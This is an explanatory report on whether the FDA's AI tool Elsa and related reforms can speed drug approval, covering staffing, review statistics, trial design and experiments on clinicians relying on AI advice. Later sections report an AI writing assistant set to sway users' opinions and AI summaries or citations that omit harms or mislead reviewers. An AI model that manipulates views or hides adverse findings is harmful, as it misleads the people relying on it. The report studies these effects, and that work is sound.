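Some reports blur the distinction between approving a drug and deciding on time. BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* (2026) cites RBC as finding that the FDA met its deadline around 75 percent of the time in the last two quarters of 2025. That would mean the FDA missed about 25 percent of its deadlines, far more than the 11 percent RBC found for the third quarter, so the 75 percent is probably the share of applications approved on time. The FDA Group gives a similar RBC figure of 78 percent for the second half of the year, compared with a usual range of 85 to 90 percent, and describes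 it as drug approvals "completed on time".

The FDA can also delay a drug without missing a goal date. Late in its review of povetacicept, Vertex's kidney drug, the agency asked the company a question, treated the answer as a major amendment, and moved the goal date back three months to February, according to BioSpace's *FDA names new temp leader, Summit rebounds from rejection*. If the FDA acts by the new date, it will count the review as on time, even though patients will have waited longer.

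### The figures for 2026

The FDA made 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 in the same period of 2025, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). For novel drugs, approvals rose from 19 to 26 and rejections from six to eight. The total is somewhat uncertain because BioSpace's *Cancer, rare disease dominate FDA approvals in H1 2026* (2026) describes the same 79 as approvals.

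These numbers are weak evidence about approval speed, since the FDA can approve more novel drugs simply because companies submitted more good applications a year earlier. The consultant Steven Grossman calls approvals "lagging indicators" and thinks approvals in the first half of 2026 largely reflect the upheaval of 2025. He also suggests that staff who feared for their jobs in early 2025 may have hurried to finish pending reviews, which would make that period an unusually high baseline.

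The lag between application and decision matters even more for judging Elsa. A priority application for a novel drug submitted on the day the tool launched had a goal date in early February 2026, and a standard one had a goal date in early June. On the ordinary timetable, almost every novel drug approved in 2025 was therefore already under review before Elsa launched. For Elsa 4.0 and HALO, launched in May 2026, the corresponding dates are January and May 2027, so the usual approval statistics can't yet cover a full review done with the connected version.

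### Fewer staff and slow rehiring

The FDA launched Elsa during the largest loss of staff in its recent history. Mass layoffs in 2025 were expected to affect about 3,500 workers, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers* (2025). In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, CDER lost 746 people and gained six, while CBER lost 194 and gained four, according to Endpoints figures cited by The FDA Group.

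The FDA has been slow to replace the staff it lost. Its *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* show that it filled 17 of the 44 new posts it had promised under the drug user-fee programme for fiscal 2025, none of them after March. It made no hires towards the next year's goal between October and December 2025. In November 2025 it announced plans to fill 1,050 positions. An official told an industry convention that by June 2026 the agency wanted about 2,200 people and had secured 600 of them. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) still reported more than 1,000 vacancies that November.

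During the government shutdown in October and November 2025, the FDA also could not accept new applications that required a fee for the new fiscal year, which may have shifted their submission dates and later their goal dates. RBC warned at the time that the shutdown could add to delays already caused by short staffing, leadership changes and inspection backlogs. At least ten people led the two main review centers between January 2025 and May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* (2026).

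Another change, which did not involve AI, could have made some reviews quicker. In October 2025 the Office of New Drugs began a pilot that let sponsors email follow-up questions after a meeting and get a reply within three business days. A company that clears up a misunderstanding this way may submit a better application.

### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025, the month Elsa launched, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The FDA promises voucher holders a decision within one to two months for products that serve federal priorities, such as meeting a major medical need or lowering drug prices. By November 2026 the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, according to a Reuters report cited by BioSpace in *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* (2026).

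The fast track does not guarantee approval, or even a decision in two months. Bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, received a voucher in October 2025, and the FDA rejected it the following February. The programme's future is also unclear. Anonymous sources told Reuters that companies could still apply for vouchers but that their applications made no progress. The FDA told BioSpace that work under the pilot was continuing.

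There is little public evidence that AI made these reviews fast. In its statement to BioSpace, the FDA said career staff were meeting its commitments for "accelerated review and enhanced engagement" and didn't mention AI. When it launched the programme, the agency described a different review process, in which a team from several disciplines would go through the material in advance and then meet for one day. It also asked companies to send the manufacturing section and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so some of the work is done before the one-to-two-month review starts.

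All FDA reviewers could use Elsa, so access to the tool doesn't explain why reviews of voucher drugs were shorter. Reviewers of those drugs may have used it more heavily, but the FDA has published no figures on that.

Vouchers can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose 100 reviews would each take 12 months, and the agency completes ten of them in two months instead. The average falls from 12 months to 11, but the median stays at 12 because most reviews are no faster. If the agency moved reviewers from other work to meet the shorter deadlines, some of the remaining 90 might take longer.

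### Did automation make up for the lost staff?

Approval times held up while thousands of people left, so it is tempting to credit automation. At the end of September 2025, CDER had the equivalent of 4,951 full-time staff. Adding back its net loss of 740 in the previous three months gives a fall of about 13 percent. If the work stayed the same and the losses were spread evenly, each remaining employee would have had to do about 15 percent more:

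1 / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 1.15

The losses were probably uneven, though. In the Office of New Drugs, which contains the main review divisions, staff time spent on the user-fee programme fell by 1.6 percent, from the equivalent of about 1,334 full-time employees in fiscal 2024 to 1,313 in fiscal 2025. This could understate the loss by September, because people who left in the summer may still count for much of the year. Even so, the figures suggest that review capacity fell far less in fiscal 2025 than the headlines about layoffs imply, and that automation therefore had less lost capacity to replace.

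The hours per application don't support the claim either. If software had replaced much of the lost labour, each review should have needed fewer staff hours, but the reported average rose. That average covers too little of Elsa's time in use to refute the claim, but the claim still needs supporting evidence, and the FDA itself says that staff losses caused missed goals.

Staff may also have met the goal dates by delaying other work. The goals don't cover reviews of applications to begin human trials, or the monitoring of drugs already on the market. Fierce Biotech reported that in 2025 the agency cancelled meetings with biotech companies about their trial plans. If reviewers put off safety monitoring to finish a new application, approval times won't reflect that effect of losing staff.

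The figures for meetings that do have goals are mixed. At end-of-phase meetings, sponsors discuss the next stage of trials with the FDA. The agency scheduled 83 percent of these meetings on time for requests received in fiscal 2024 and 91 percent for requests received in fiscal 2025. For another common type of request, the share of written responses it sent on time fell from 89 to 85 percent. An AI tool could plausibly help with both, but Elsa was available for only a third of fiscal 2025.

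### Why the public data can't isolate Elsa

The FDA opened Elsa to its whole staff at once, so there was no comparable group of reviewers without it. A comparison of reviews before and after June 2025 therefore also includes the effects of the layoffs, the shutdown, the vouchers and the turnover of directors. The tool itself later changed too, first with a new main model and then with the connection to HALO, which further complicates later comparisons.

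Comparing users with non-users would not solve this, because use was optional and reviewers may turn to Elsa mainly for the longest applications. Outsiders can't make the comparison anyway, because the agency has published no usage data by application. The agency could probably learn more internally by linking the prompts it stores to the hours its scientists already report. That would show which stages of review involve the most AI use, but not whether the tool or the type of application explains any difference in hours.

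### A study that could measure the effect

The FDA can't easily take Elsa away from half its reviewers now, but it could introduce the next major feature to a few divisions at a time. Suppose 24 review divisions were willing to test an agent that checks laboratory tables for signs of liver injury. The FDA would randomly divide them into four groups of six and give the agent to a new group every six months. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. At each stage before the last, some divisions have the tool and others don't, so a shutdown or hiring freeze would affect both.

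The intervals need to be long because a standard review of a novel drug takes about a year. If a new group started every three months, every division would have the agent before the first standard review reached its goal date. The researchers should also time individual stages, such as the medical reviewer's work on the safety section. That would show any time saved even if the approval letter still went out on the goal date.

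If the FDA didn't want to delay access for anyone, it could randomise training instead. Some divisions would receive intensive help with the tool and others only the usual instructions. The effect of using the tool could then be estimated as:

Effect of use = difference in average hours / difference in share of applications using the tool

For example, if reviews in the trained divisions took 300 fewer hours on average and these divisions used the tool on 70 percent of applications, compared with 40 percent elsewhere, the estimated saving would be 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 hours for each application on which reviewers used the tool because of the training. This estimate is valid only if the training changes hours solely by changing how often reviewers use the tool. A course that also taught people to write shorter reviews would bias it.

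A bigger difficulty is the small number of novel drugs. The FDA receives about 70 applications for novel products a year. Suppose 35 go to divisions with the tool and 35 to divisions without it, and hours vary between applications with a standard deviation of half the average. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the saving would have to be about:

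2.8 × 0.5 × √(2/35) ≈ 0.33

A one-year trial would therefore probably miss any reduction in hours smaller than one-third. The FDA received 3,454 manufacturing supplements, which are requests to change how a company makes an approved drug, in fiscal 2025. Under the same assumptions, a trial on those could detect a saving of about 5 percent. Both calculations are optimistic because they treat every application as independent, although those within a division tend to resemble one another. A saving on supplements wouldn't prove that the tool helps with a novel drug, but it would be better evidence than officials' anecdotes about time saved.

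If the trial measures only hours, a tool that saves time but leads reviewers to miss problems could look good. The trial should also record how many review cycles each application needs. If the tool helps reviewers find real defects, more applications may receive a complete response letter and need a second cycle, which would delay approval but could protect patients. Fewer cycles are an improvement only if reviewers aren't missing problems.

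For that reason the researchers would also follow approved drugs for later safety actions, such as new warnings or withdrawals. These are uncommon and can come years after approval, so a short trial would provide little evidence about them. For a quicker check, experienced reviewers could re-examine a random sample of applications, without knowing which divisions had used the tool, and count the important findings that the original reviews had missed. In the diabetes example, they would look for the third liver patient in the laboratory tables and check whether the original review mentioned that patient.

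## How much faster approval could become

Until someone runs such a trial, a simple model can give an upper limit on the time that tools like Elsa could save. The limit depends on what share of a review is work that software can speed up, and what share of a drug's development time the review takes up.

### Half the work, five times faster

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation gains little if the rest takes as long as before. His argument, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

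1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The FDA officials' estimate, relayed by Skadden, that staff spent about half their time gathering information gives p = 0.5. Suppose AI makes this part five times faster, even after counting the time needed to check its output:

(1 − 0.5) + 0.5/5 = 0.6

Each review would then take 40 percent fewer hours, which would cut the FDA's average for a novel product from 7,849 staff hours to about 4,700.

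The factor of five is only an illustration, but the result doesn't depend on it very much. Gathering twice as fast would save 25 percent, and even instantaneous gathering would save only 50 percent. The estimate of p matters more. If software can take over only a fifth of the hours, doing that work five times faster saves 16 percent.

Half may well be too high, because reviewers learn about a drug while they gather the evidence. A reviewer checking the diabetes tablet's laboratory tables for liver enzymes may also notice odd kidney values. A reviewer who receives a finished liver table loses that chance, or spends some of the saved time reading the laboratory tables anyway.

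### The review as part of the whole

Human trials typically last five to ten years, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). A standard review of a novel drug adds about 12 months. If a 40 percent cut in the work shortened the review by 40 percent, the drug would arrive 4.8 months sooner. The table compares that with two more drastic changes.

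| | Trials last 5 years | Trials last 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first human trial to approval | 72 months | 132 months |
| Saved if the review is 40 percent shorter | 4.8 months (7 percent) | 4.8 months (4 percent) |
| Saved if the review is instantaneous | 12 months (17 percent) | 12 months (9 percent) |
| Saved if the trials take half as long | 30 months (42 percent) | 60 months (45 percent) |

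For a drug with priority review, which takes about eight months, the 40 percent cut saves only 3.2 months. The table also leaves out the years of laboratory work before the first trial. Including them would make the review's share smaller still.

If a new drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, approving it 4.8 months sooner would prevent about 400 additional deaths. But a faster review only helps with drugs that get as far as an application, and about 90 percent of the candidates that enter human trials are never approved.

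### Why saved hours may not bring decisions forward

The 4.8-month figure assumes that every saved hour brings the decision closer, but FDA teams tend to finish near the goal date. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that review deadlines make decisions pile up just before the deadline. If Elsa saves a medical reviewer three weeks, the reviewer may spend them on another application without changing the decision date.

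To get earlier decisions, the agency and industry would probably have to agree on earlier goal dates. Congress made a similar change in 1997, when it shortened the standard review time to ten months, according to Harvard Magazine.

Tighter deadlines could also be risky. In an earlier study, Carpenter counted how many drugs approved between 1993 and 2005 later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American label. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected figures, which are 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others. Those percentages correspond to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few mistakes in the data could change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted that he had left out four or five warnings and said that the FDA's own records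 also had gaps.

The link remains disputed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contains clear data errors and ignores obvious factors that could explain its result. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the question and access to the agency's records.

Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern where no formal deadline applied. In the United States, 15 percent of approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, about twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of harm, including deaths, even after the researchers accounted for disease type and other differences.

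Cohen and colleagues think regulators hurry to finish pending work. If heavy workloads are the reason, a tool that saves hours could make December decisions safer without making them earlier. If regulators mainly want to show a respectable number of approvals by the end of the year, the tool would help much less. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because they lacked rejection dates.

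Factory inspections and questions to the sponsor also limit how much time faster reading can save. Amdahl's law assumes that tasks follow one another, but the parts of an FDA review run in parallel. Suppose the medical review of the diabetes tablet takes eight months, and the manufacturing review, including a factory inspection, takes ten. Cutting the medical review by 40 percent shortens it to 4.8 months, but the agency still needs ten months to decide.

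AI could save more time here by helping reviewers ask questions earlier. If the reviewer finds the third liver patient in month seven, the sponsor may not get the hospital records in time, and the application may end in a complete response letter. Finding the patient in month two would give the sponsor five more months to answer. Avoiding that letter could save more time than shortening the review by 40 percent, because the sponsor needs time to prepare a resubmission and most resubmissions then face a six-month review.

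Sponsors can use AI too, and Skadden advises them to run submissions through it before filing. This could remove gaps and inconsistencies that would otherwise slow the agency's review. But AI also makes extra pages easier to produce, and an application can already exceed 100,000 pages.

Sponsors already tend to send the FDA too much information when they are unsure what it wants, according to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up clinical research. Some applications for a first human trial contain more than six months of data on the drug's stability, although the FDA recommends only enough to cover the length of the trial.

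With 40 percent less work per application, the same staff could handle about 67 percent more applications (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). If the number of applications, or the work in each one, grew by that much, the saving would disappear. The number of new drug applications probably won't grow that fast, since each one still needs expensive trials. Requests for advice, protocol amendments and answers to questions could multiply more easily because writing is a larger part of the work of preparing them.

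### Where the next bottleneck would be

Suppose an agency can review 100 applications a year and inspect the factories for 110. If AI cuts review work by 40 percent, the same reviewers can handle 167 applications, but inspections still limit the agency to 110 decisions, a tenth more than before. Mondaq's *More Questions About Operation TrialBlazer* similarly argues that any gain in trial efficiency needs matching staff and inspection capacity at the FDA.

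The official who signs can also become the bottleneck. Suppose an office director has 1,000 hours a year for reading action packages and each takes 20 hours, so the director can read 50. If the teams deliver 80, the agency has to appoint more people who can sign, let packages wait, or have the director read less of each one. An AI summary would make it tempting to justify reading less, but a director who relies on the summary is less likely to catch a mistake the reviewers made.

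Trials would limit approvals the most if AI also helped companies find many more promising drugs. Each candidate needs patients, and HHS describes enrolment as one of the most significant bottlenecks in clinical development. It cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5 percent of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70 percent were willing to take part. Doctors often lack the time to find a suitable trial and explain it, and many patients live far from a hospital that runs one. Hospitals might be able to ease these problems with an LLM, but the FDA can't.

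### Approving bad drugs and delaying good ones

A faster review shortens the wait for useful drugs. If speed made reviewers less careful, it would also let through more harmful or ineffective ones. Statisticians call approving an ineffective drug a type I error and rejecting an effective one a type II error. Trials conventionally limit the chance of a type I error to 2.5 percent and the chance of a type II error to about 20 percent.

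Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether the 2.5 percent threshold suits every disease. Their method chooses the design with the lowest expected harm. In simplified form:

Expected harm = P(ineffective) × α × harm of approving it + P(effective) × β × harm of rejecting it + harm to patients during the trial

Here α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes and β is the chance that an effective one fails. The researchers estimated the harms from US data on the burden of each disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), the working paper behind the study, cautiously assumes that every ineffective drug also has side effects. The researchers then looked for the combination of patient numbers and threshold that minimised the expected harm.

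For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment in their model, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times the conventional threshold. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the conventional one. The 2015 version gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

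A small calculation shows why the answer varies so much. Take 100 ineffective and 100 effective drugs, and test each in a trial of conventional size:

| Threshold | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 2.5 | 20 |
| 25 percent | 25 | 1.7 |

Under the looser threshold, the regulator approves 22.5 more ineffective drugs and 18.3 more effective ones. This does less harm overall if rejecting an effective drug is more than about 1.2 times as bad as approving an ineffective one (22.5/18.3 ≈ 1.2). That is easy to believe for pancreatic cancer but much harder for the diabetes tablet, because the tablet can injure the liver and patients could take other medicines instead.

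The results depend on how one values the harms, and people disagree about that. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a company that could be sued over them. Their method makes these values explicit but can't determine which are right.

It is also unclear which error the FDA's incentives favour. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary that draws on the working paper, argues that the agency is too cautious because the victims of a bad drug are identifiable, whereas nobody can name the people who died waiting for a good one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the agency is also under pressure to approve too readily, because the number of approvals is visible at once while side effects may take years to emerge, and because companies and patient groups usually campaign for approval.

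### Whether AI changes the standard of proof

Elsa can help reviewers find documents faster, which reduces the work of applying the 2.5 percent threshold. It doesn't set the threshold, and officials can leave it unchanged. But making analysis easier can still change how strict a review is in practice.

With an agent that writes code, a reviewer could check the tablet's safety in 20 groups of patients instead of three. If the drug is equally safe in all of them and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

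1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Reviewers who followed up every alarm from the tool would ask sponsors for more data and might delay good drugs. If the tool tended to leave harms out of its summaries, the review would become more lenient. Either way, the standard would change without anyone having decided to change it.

AI could also change which threshold is best. If better monitoring after approval let the FDA detect a harmful drug in six months instead of three years, approving one by mistake would do less damage. The best threshold under the model would then be looser. This holds only if the monitoring is that good and the agency acts on the results.

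Some changes to the standard have little to do with AI. In June 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance under which one good late-stage trial plus confirmatory evidence will often be enough, according to HHS. The FDA traditionally expected two trials. An ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5 percent threshold, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. The confirmatory evidence, which might come from laboratory work or a related disease, has to provide the assurance that the second trial would have given.

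The FDA has been more conservative about Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence and may therefore need fewer patients. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, the agency's first proposed method for designing them is to calibrate the analysis to the type I error rate. A company that does this can use newer statistics but must still meet a conventional limit on false approvals.

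### Is regulation the main obstacle?

The best-known optimistic forecast for AI in medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, whose company made Elsa's first main model. Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expected clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than many people think. In his view, trials are slow in large part because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work, and drugs designed with AI would work better. He pointed to the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators cleared in about nine months.

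The statistics of trials partly support him. For a conventional trial that compares two groups:

Patients per group ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the drug's average effect and σ is the usual variation between patients. If the effect is a quarter of that variation, each group needs about 250 patients. If the effect is twice as large, about 63 are enough.

However, a stronger effect does not make rare harms easier to find. If the diabetes tablet injures the liver in one patient in 600, about 1,800 people have to take it for a 95 percent chance of at least one case. The vaccine trials were also unusually quick because the virus was spreading widely, so researchers soon had enough infections to compare the groups. Heart attacks among people with diabetes accumulate much more slowly.

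Critics of such forecasts doubt that intelligence is the scarce resource. The economist Tyler Cowen, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2025, expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to yearly economic growth, because people and institutions would remain bottlenecks. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, makes a similar point about medicine. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes him as saying that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success". He thinks sponsors often design trials poorly, and a faster regulator can't correct a trial's design once the trial is over.

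Part of the disagreement arises because people use "regulation" to mean either the time an agency takes to read an application or the evidence its rules require. Elsa can reduce the reading time, but if the evidence requirements are the main obstacle, as many optimists believe, making approval much faster would require changing the rules.

### The US plan to speed up trials

Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS launched on 22 June 2026, deals mainly with the requirements and with delays outside the FDA. It aims to win back early trials from countries such as China and Australia. HHS admits that the FDA has not clearly explained what sponsors need for a first human trial, and expects clearer rules to save them as much as six to 12 months. Much of that saving would come before the first patient takes the drug, so it would add to the savings in the table above.

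The plan also includes a pilot in which research institutions help sponsors prepare their first application and the FDA reviews it in parts as they arrive. A telephone line is now available for general questions about early trials. Elsa could plausibly help staff with both, but the time it could save is modest. Sponsors apply for a first trial an average of 380 days after requesting an early meeting with the FDA, and they spend up to 60 of those days waiting for the meeting. Even if AI eliminated all 60 days, the interval would shrink by only about 16 percent.

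HHS's own figures suggest that the main delay in starting a first trial comes after the FDA's review. That review takes 30 days, which is comparable to the Chinese and Australian ones, but ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can then add up to 13 months. Harpreet Singh, a former director of one of the agency's cancer divisions, attributed the main delays to the trial sites rather than the agency, according to BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*. Singh now works for a company that runs trials for sponsors, so she sees the hospital delays directly.

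The FDA is considering a rule that would let one ethics committee approve the protocol for all the hospitals in a trial. The chief executive of Saol Therapeutics told BioSpace that this alone could save six to 12 months. Heidi Gertner, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, warned that hospitals' committees usually don't want to give up their oversight.

It is too early to judge Operation TrialBlazer by its results. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026) describes most of the plan as proposals, non-binding draft guidance, requests for information and voluntary pilots. Pagliarulo and DiAngelo write in *Making sense of Operation TrialBlazer* that many of the plan's FDA policies were already under way. Mondaq's *Operation TrialBlazer* asks whether HHS is putting speed ahead of rigorous evidence, and whether the FDA has the capacity to carry out the plan.

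A more ambitious programme followed on 30 September. The government's health research agency, ARPA-H, will fund teams for five years to test running trials without separate phases, analysing data during a trial, and using more automation. The programme's manager, Daria Fedyukina, said that savings were hard to predict but that she saw no reason not to aim for half the usual time or less (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*).

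If the programme succeeded, AI inside the FDA would matter more, because review would take up a larger share of the total time. Halving a five-year set of trials to 30 months would raise a 12-month review from 17 to 29 percent of the time spent on trials and review together. Shortening that review by 40 percent would then cut the total by 11 percent instead of 7. Analysing data during the trial could also give reviewers more to read well before the application arrives.

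## Experiments on people and models that judge with AI help

A faster review is an improvement only if the agency's decisions don't get worse. The most direct test would have drug reviewers assess the same application with and without an AI tool. The closest experiments had doctors diagnose patients from written cases or images, and scientists review research papers for conferences.

The doctors' cases have known answers, so researchers can count how often AI advice led to a mistake, which they can rarely do for a drug approval. Peer review lacks known answers but is more like a regulator's work. The reviewer reads a long technical document whose authors want it accepted, then writes an evaluation. A more senior person decides, largely on the basis of several such evaluations.

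The doctors had only minutes for each case. An FDA medical reviewer has months, can ask the sponsor for more data and hands the review to a supervisor, which should make it easier to catch a wrong answer. But a statement about a 100,000-page application is much harder to check than one about a short case, and people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It is therefore unclear whether drug reviewers would make more or fewer of these mistakes than the doctors did.

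### Accepting a wrong answer

The usual explanation of automation bias is limited attention. When a tool is nearly always right, most checks find nothing, so people check less and miss the occasional error. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which traces this explanation to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, adds that LLMs' fluent explanations make their answers more credible. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no study that tested it directly.

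The largest effects in that review come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
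|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderate | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Extensive | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The AI system was fictitious, and 30 percent of its later suggestions were wrong, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

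Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with an LLM in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations had no errors. The researchers inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

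Doctors who saw the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the doctors did equally well on the rest, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large:

14 / 0.5 = 28 percentage points

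The trial compared wrong advice with right advice but had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with a flawed tool did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include that comparison. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. Correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, though this must refer to the odds, since a probability above 10 percent can't rise tenfold.

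How much harm this does in practice depends on how often the tool is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI in a randomised trial. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist adopted its error and did worse as a result:

Share of readings harmed = share where the AI is wrong × share of those errors adopted

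120/5,264 × 12/120 ≈ 0.2 percent

These pathologists adopted one in ten of the AI's errors, and the AI made few. The search tool that FDA scientists tested on guidance documents gave wrong or irrelevant answers to 13 percent of questions. If its users also adopted one error in ten, it would mislead them on 1.3 percent of questions. If they adopted half, as people might when checking takes hours, the figure would be 6.5 percent.

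Correct advice can outweigh these losses, but the average benefit varies between trials. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from LLMs, summarises three. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better choices about how to treat patients but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI advice did improve diagnosis. Regulators who count on AI to save time may find, as in the second trial, that it improves judgements but slows them down.

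### Citations, summaries and drafts

An AI tool can also influence a reviewer through what it presents first, what it leaves out and which sources it shows. A summary of the diabetes tablet's trials could open with "no patient died of liver failure" or with "three patients showed signs of serious liver injury". Both statements could be true, but a reader who starts with the first may take less interest in the details.

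Citations are supposed to protect against this by sending readers back to the source, and FDA officials pointed to them when defending Elsa's document libraries. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how citations affect doctors. They built an agent called CORA that searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease and answers with links to the passages it used. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone and then saw CORA's answers. For each CORA answer, the doctor judged whether the cited passages supported it and could then change their own.

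On average CORA helped a great deal. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. But in 48 decisions the doctor had been right at first and CORA was wrong:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Kept the right answer | Abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 8 | 15 |
| None supports it | 23 | 2 |

When CORA was wrong, no citation could have proved its answer. Chanda and colleagues think the doctors were misled by passages that were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. A summary of the tablet's trials might say "no serious liver injury" and cite a page stating that doctors tested every patient's liver monthly. The page is real and relevant, but it doesn't give the test results.

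The numbers in the table are small, and the researchers did not choose at random which wrong answers came with convincing citations, so the questions with those answers may have been harder. Some of the overall gain may also have come from looking at the question a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. Even so, a reviewer who opens each citation could be misled if they check only whether the page covers the right subject.

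Writing with an AI assistant can also shift the writer's opinions. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an LLM writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Most people probably hold their views on social media less firmly than a medical reviewer holds a view of a drug after months of work. The risk is greater early in a review, when the reviewer has read little and a draft already describes the drug as well tolerated.

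A trial in ordinary clinics found no such influence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot assisted with some consultations and not others. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had used it, they did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison would not reveal occasional omissions, because one missing fact in a few notes would hardly change the overall results.

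LLMs are also influenced by what comes earlier in a conversation, including their own answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an LLM that judged all the criticisms of a research paper in a single session. For one paper, it rated three similar concerns about replication as significant, with almost identical reasoning each time, while experts consistently rated them marginal. The LLM seems to have reused its judgment of the first concern for the other two.

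An agent that assesses the tablet's liver cases one after another could make the same mistake. If it decides that the first patient's hepatitis is unrelated to the drug, it may dismiss the next two cases as well. Starting a new session for each patient should prevent this, although the agent would then have to reread the background every time.

### Scores and decisions in peer review

Large AI conferences judge thousands of papers a year and record every score, so researchers can look for an effect of AI on final decisions. Latona and colleagues estimated from the text of reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that at least 15.8 percent were AI-assisted. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that those reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than other reviews of the same papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports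 that papers with an AI-assisted review were also accepted more often than similar papers without one, by 3.1 percentage points overall and 4.9 points for borderline papers.

An estimate like this can't separate the effect of the LLM from the traits of the reviewers who choose to use it. Reviewers short of time, for example, may be more likely both to use an LLM and to accept a paper. Two randomised experiments avoid this problem.

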